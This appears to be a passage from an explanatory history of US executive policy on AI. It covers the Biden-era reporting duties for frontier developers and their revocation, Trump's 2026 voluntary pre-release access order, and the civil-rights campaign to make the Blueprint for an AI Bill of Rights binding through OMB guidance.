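The objection is stronger against the form of the duty, because open-ended reporting on safety tests looks more like supervision than a study of industrial capacity. But Mehra thought courts would probably defer to Trump if he required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. The disagreement was therefore largely about how closely a president must tie such a demand to national defense. No court settled that question before Trump revoked the order.

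The US Chamber of Commerce, NetChoice and the Software and Information Industry Association criticized the order more broadly, amid concerns that it could crush innovation. Republican Senator Ted Cruz said the draft created "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures". Mehra argued that compliance could delay products and weaken American companies against China, but had no dollar figures for the cost.

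The reporting burden appears small. Commerce estimated that its proposed survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies newly required to answer. If there were 15 such companies, each would spend about 330 hours on average, a trivial amount for a business that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Companies probably worried more about the risk of a leak, which the estimate does not account for. Commerce described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

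### From the first survey to revocation

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would require regular reporting. In the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would help the government keep pace with AI. Alan Estevez, who headed the bureau, said it would build on a "long history conducting defense industrial base surveys". His description also supported the legal argument for using the act.

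Under the proposal in the Federal Register, a company would email the bureau each quarter if it was training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, acquiring a large computing cluster, or planning to do either within six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop emailing. The bureau would use a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

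The bureau also changed the definition of a cluster, raising the minimum connection speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in one data center. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all well-resourced technology companies.

Public comments on the proposed reporting rule closed on 11 October 2024. The policy database AGORA marked the rule as not finalized, based on a copy collected that November (AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024)). Commerce had still not issued a final rule, which would have been harder to undo, when Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025.

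### Executive Order 14409, June 2026

Trump issued his own order on the most advanced models on 2 June 2026. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom officials and developers would choose together. The order states that nothing in its section on these models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* pointed out that developers keep control over when they release a model.

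Biden's order did not give the government a veto either. It required companies to report to the government, but officials received only written information, including the companies' own test results. Trump's order makes participation voluntary, but lets officials examine the model itself if a company agrees.

Executive Order 14110 selected models by a compute threshold, whereas Executive Order 14409 provides for classified tests of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. This process could cover a capable model that took little compute to train, if its developer submits it for testing. It would not cover a model whose main danger was biological, or one that was good at evading human control, unless the model also had advanced cyber abilities.

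The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned of gaps if major developers refuse to take part, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also noted that the administration had used compulsion elsewhere, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

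## The campaign to make the Blueprint binding, and the order's civil-rights provisions

Civil-rights groups saw the promised executive order as a chance to make the Blueprint binding. On 25 July 2023, four days after the White House announced the company pledges, *Wired* published "The White House Already Knows How to Make AI Safer" by Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint. He urged Biden to use the order to put the Blueprint's practices into effect.

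### Three letters and a separate one from the ACLU

On 3 August nine organizations, including the NAACP, CDT, Data & Society and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote to Biden and Harris. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to the White House on Forthcoming AI Executive Order* gives the full text, which cites Venkatasubramanian's article. Their main demand was that Biden make the Blueprint binding on all federal agencies, contractors and grantees. Agencies and contractors would then have to stop using any automated system that did not follow the five principles. State and local police who bought automated systems with federal grants would also have to comply.

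The groups wanted no exemption for law enforcement or national security, where the Blueprint had been most lenient. They asked for plans from agencies within 90 days and full implementation within a year. They wanted new regulations, limits on the data agencies and contractors collect, a White House council on AI, and more informative public lists of the AI systems agencies use.

OMB was already preparing guidance on how agencies should use AI, and the groups wrote that this guidance alone would not make the Blueprint binding policy. On 5 September more than 60 organizations, now including several large unions, repeated the point in a letter that the Center for American Progress (2023) sent to the White House. They said they "would not consider it sufficient to merely include" the Blueprint in OMB's guidance.

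The ACLU sent its own letter, *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023), on the same day as the nine groups. The ACLU wanted the Blueprint's goals to apply across the private sector as well, especially where AI could damage people's chances in life. It also asked Biden to have each civil-rights enforcement agency write a plan for pursuing discriminatory uses of AI under existing law. The harms listed in the letter included at least five cases in which police had wrongly arrested Black men after faulty facial-recognition matches.

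On 11 October, sixteen Democratic members of Congress, led by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal, backed the campaign. They wanted the principles to bind agencies whenever they developed, bought, funded, deployed or regulated automated systems that could affect people's rights. They argued that people's basic rights would not "take a back seat" as AI spread if the government made this commitment (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2023).

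### The business objection

The US Chamber of Commerce opposed the idea, telling Axios in August that binding requirements would be too burdensome, and hard to enforce without guidance on implementing them. Jordan Crenshaw, a senior vice president at the Chamber's technology center, said the change "would not be helpful to U.S. competitiveness" and would contradict what the White House had said when it launched the Blueprint.

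Crenshaw was right that officials had presented the Blueprint as non-binding, but they had not promised to keep it that way, and Lander and Nelson had suggested requirements for federal contractors as early as 2021. The complaint about missing guidance was weaker, since the nine groups had asked OMB to write detailed instructions for each principle. The argument about competitiveness is harder to judge. The groups' letters concerned AI that the government used or paid for, so their proposals would have had little direct effect on companies without federal contracts or grants, though the ACLU wanted more.

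### Whose idea of safety?

The campaigners worried that the White House had begun to treat AI policy as a problem about future models. Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the Blueprint and served as OSTP's acting director, made a version of this argument that summer with the philosopher Seth Lazar in *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). They observed that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research even as they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Governments were also taking an interest in AI safety, and Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large models.

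Lazar and Nelson did not dismiss the dangers of advanced AI, but they argued that the field's mostly technical agenda could not answer critical questions and that only a "sociotechnical approach" could limit both current and potential dangers. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar explains this as placing the risks of a technical system within the broader social systems around it. On this view, testing a model on its own is incomplete, because the harm also depends on who uses the model, on whom, and under what rules. The Blueprint had similarly defined its scope by a system's effects on people.

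Politico had a different complaint, which was about money. In October 2023 it reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker backed by Silicon Valley billionaires and tied to leading AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Lazzaro's (2023) summary for Fortune. In December Politico reported on the role that RAND, a research organization, played in drafting Biden's order. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* also traced the funding of one new group, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, to Open Philanthropy through another organization. The founder of a second group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, said he was paying for it himself.

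The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* later quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, responding to questions about outside influence. He said he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Congress had passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

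Buchanan's reply addresses his own conduct, but not whether people with similar funding and concerns had an outsized share of the conversation. The reports are fairly good evidence that these people had access, but weaker evidence that their access pushed civil rights aside. Showing that would require earlier drafts of the order or testimony about what officials cut. Foundations were also paying for work on the other side of the argument. In November 2023, Harris announced that ten of them had committed an initial $200 million to aims that included preventing discrimination and protecting workers' rights.

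### The signed order against the demands

Biden did not make the Blueprint binding as a whole. In section 2(d) of the order, he declared that his administration would not tolerate the use of AI to disadvantage people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice", and he named the Blueprint as one of several steps to build on. Agencies had to follow this principle "as appropriate", which left them a lot of discretion. Later sections of the order set firmer duties.

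| What the groups wanted | What the order provided |
|---|---|
| The Blueprint binding on agencies | Partly. OMB had to require practices "derived from" the Blueprint and NIST's framework |
| Binding on contractors | Partly. OMB had to make recommendations on AI that agencies buy, and find a way to align those contracts with its guidance |
| Binding on grantees | No general duty |
| No exemption for police | Partly. OMB's guidance had to cover federal police, but a separate instruction on discrimination left out enforcement powers |
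| No exemption for national security | No. Biden left national security systems to a separate memorandum |
| Plans in 90 days, full implementation in a year | No overall deadline. OMB had 150 days to write its guidance |
| New regulations | Mostly guidance, plans and reports |
| Limits on data collection | No. OMB had to review the personal data that agencies buy and seek advice on privacy assessments |
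| A White House council and better public lists of AI uses | Yes |

The order's most important link to the Blueprint is section 10.1(b)(iv), which required OMB to set minimum practices for any government use of AI that affects people's rights or safety. These were to include, "where appropriate", consulting the public, checking data quality, reducing algorithmic discrimination, telling people that AI is in use, monitoring systems after deployment, and giving people human consideration and a remedy when a decision goes against them.

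That list covers much of the Blueprint, but section 10.1(b)(iv) omits the Blueprint's calls for an explanation of each decision, a way to opt out of automation where appropriate, and strict limits on data collection. Biden also acted through OMB's guidance, the route that the September signatories had called insufficient.

### Courts, benefits, housing and hiring

Section 7 deals directly with civil rights. It required the attorney general to coordinate enforcement of existing anti-discrimination law where AI was involved, and to convene the heads of federal civil-rights offices within 90 days. This met part of the ACLU's request, although the order did not require each agency to write an enforcement plan.

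The attorney general also had a year to report on AI in criminal justice, from sentencing and bail to police surveillance and predictive policing, and to recommend safeguards and limits on its use. The report might lead to later reforms, but requiring it did not give a person on a police watch list like the one the Blueprint described an immediate right to an explanation.

The provisions on public benefits come closer to the Blueprint. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had 180 days to publish a plan for how states and localities use automated systems in the programs it administers. The plan was to address notice to recipients, regular checks for unjust denials, and appeals to human reviewers. The Agriculture Department had to issue similar guidance for its benefit programs. These provisions address the kind of failure in OSTP's case of the woman who lost her home care because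 of a state algorithm. However, HHS only had to write a plan "such as to promote" these protections and did not have to impose them on the states.

The order set a 180-day deadline for guidance on tenant-screening software. The housing department had already promised this guidance when the Blueprint came out. It had to cover how credit, eviction and criminal records can lead to unlawful discrimination. The Labor Department had a year to advise federal contractors on how to avoid discrimination when using AI to hire. Biden could only encourage the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to make the companies they regulate check their lending models for bias.

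Most of this work explained or enforced existing laws. That limits its novelty, but a landlord who ignores guidance on the Fair Housing Act can still lose a lawsuit under the act itself. Agencies also appear to have met the order's 180-day and 270-day deadlines, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024).

### OMB's memo and its replacement

OMB issued its guidance, Memorandum M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, 150 days after Biden signed the order. The Center for American Progress, which had helped lead the campaign, acknowledged that the memo established new requirements, including minimum practices for AI that affects rights and safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024, only a month later than the one-year deadline in the letters, to comply or stop using any noncompliant AI, unless they obtained an extension.

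An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice for a particular system after deciding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. The memo did not cover national security systems or the intelligence agencies.

Grants were a larger gap, because OMB had expressly exempted them from the mandatory practices, as Bateyko and Levy (2025) found in *One Bad NOFO?*. Advocacy groups had asked OMB during the comment period to apply the same rules to grants, and Bateyko and Levy took this as a sign that the omission was deliberate. OMB suggested that agencies could apply the practices to grants voluntarily, but there is little evidence that they did.

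Bateyko and Levy illustrate the problem with a case close to one in the Blueprint. The housing department gave public housing officials money for crime prevention, including security cameras. Some officials used the cameras to monitor their own residents, tracking them with facial recognition and using recordings of lease violations to justify evictions. When members of Congress complained, the department replied that nobody had broken the grant's rules. It later banned automated surveillance in future grants.

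To see how common such conditions were, Bateyko and Levy collected 40,514 notices of federal grants from 2009 to 2024, excluding defense and intelligence agencies. They searched the notices for terms such as "machine learning" and read the matches. Among the 407 opportunities that funded AI or encouraged its use, they found only nine grant programs with criteria or conditions specific to AI. Most of the notices predate the memo, so the low number mainly reflects earlier practice. But they also read 22 agencies' plans for complying with the memo and found only two brief mentions of grants or financial assistance.

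The groups had treated OMB guidance as second best, yet it outlasted the order. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while M-24-10 stayed in place until OMB replaced it with M-25-21 that April. OMB replaced the memo instead of dropping it partly because a 2020 law required guidance on agencies' use of AI. The new memo kept minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing, human oversight and a way to appeal, and still allowed waivers. It dropped the specific duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. Like its predecessor, it does not apply to grants.

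### Twenty-seven requirements against nine

Critics who thought the order favored safety over civil rights could cite the number of requirements in each area. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, a Congressional Research Service report (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024), listed 27 requirements on safety and security. Chun and colleagues compared that figure with nine on bias and civil rights, and said such totals "arguably provide a loose sense of priorities".

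The count by section is a loose measure. Four of the 27 entries concern a single project, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and another four concern labels and other ways to identify AI-generated content. The count also leaves out civil-rights work elsewhere in the order. OMB's minimum practices, which did more for the Blueprint than anything in section 7, are counted under federal use of AI, which has 29 requirements. Harris and Jaikaran also excluded from their tables any tasks that Biden only encouraged independent regulators to do, which removes the items on mortgage and credit models.

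Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 requirements in the whole order and warned that they vary greatly in scale and complexity. When its researchers sorted them by subject instead of by section, equity and civil rights ranked second, after the hiring of AI experts for the government.

The researchers' figures on deadlines give the critics better support. About 90 percent of the requirements in the safety section had a fixed date, compared with 64 percent in the civil-rights section, and the researchers had found earlier that agencies verifiably carried out tasks with deadlines at a considerably higher rate than tasks without them. Some of the gap in deadlines, however, exists because enforcing discrimination law has no natural end date.

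### The reactions and the administration's defense

The groups that had signed the letters reacted differently to the order. CDT was relieved that it dealt with existing harms as well as the risks of future models. Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, was less satisfied with how the administration presented its policy.

Chen was responding to Vice President Harris's speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she attended Britain's AI Safety Summit. According to the White House transcript, Harris began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, which she called profound threats that demand global action. She then turned to harms that had already happened. When a faulty algorithm throws an older man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a father whom police had jailed because of biased facial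 recognition, a case much like one in Nelson's dedication of the Blueprint a year earlier. She concluded that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals.

Bruce Reed gave Politico a similar answer, saying that he worried about both present and future harms. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) objected to framing AI policy around safety at all. He noted that many had applauded Harris for bringing up current harms, but thought her speech still "firmly anchored policymaking to 'safe AI'". Two weeks after the order, Arati Prabhakar was still describing the Blueprint, which campaigners had wanted to make binding, as "a statement about what we value" (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

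The order supports Harris and Reed on coverage, since it addressed discrimination in courts, benefits, housing, hiring and lending, and led to binding rules for many of the government's own systems. It supports them less on force, because developers of the largest models had to answer the Commerce Department's questions, while landlords and employers mostly received advice about laws they already had to follow. They were treated differently partly because a statute let Biden demand information for national defense, but he had no comparable power to make every private employer audit its hiring software.

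Legal limits do not explain how the order treated grants. In it, Biden told agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a federal screening framework. As Bateyko and Levy pointed out, the administration was willing to attach conditions to grants to reduce biological risks, but not for AI that affects people's rights. The reason may have been practical, since checking where a laboratory buys its DNA is much easier than auditing the software of every city and housing authority that receives federal money. But the housing department's later ban on automated surveillance shows that some conditions would have been simple to write.
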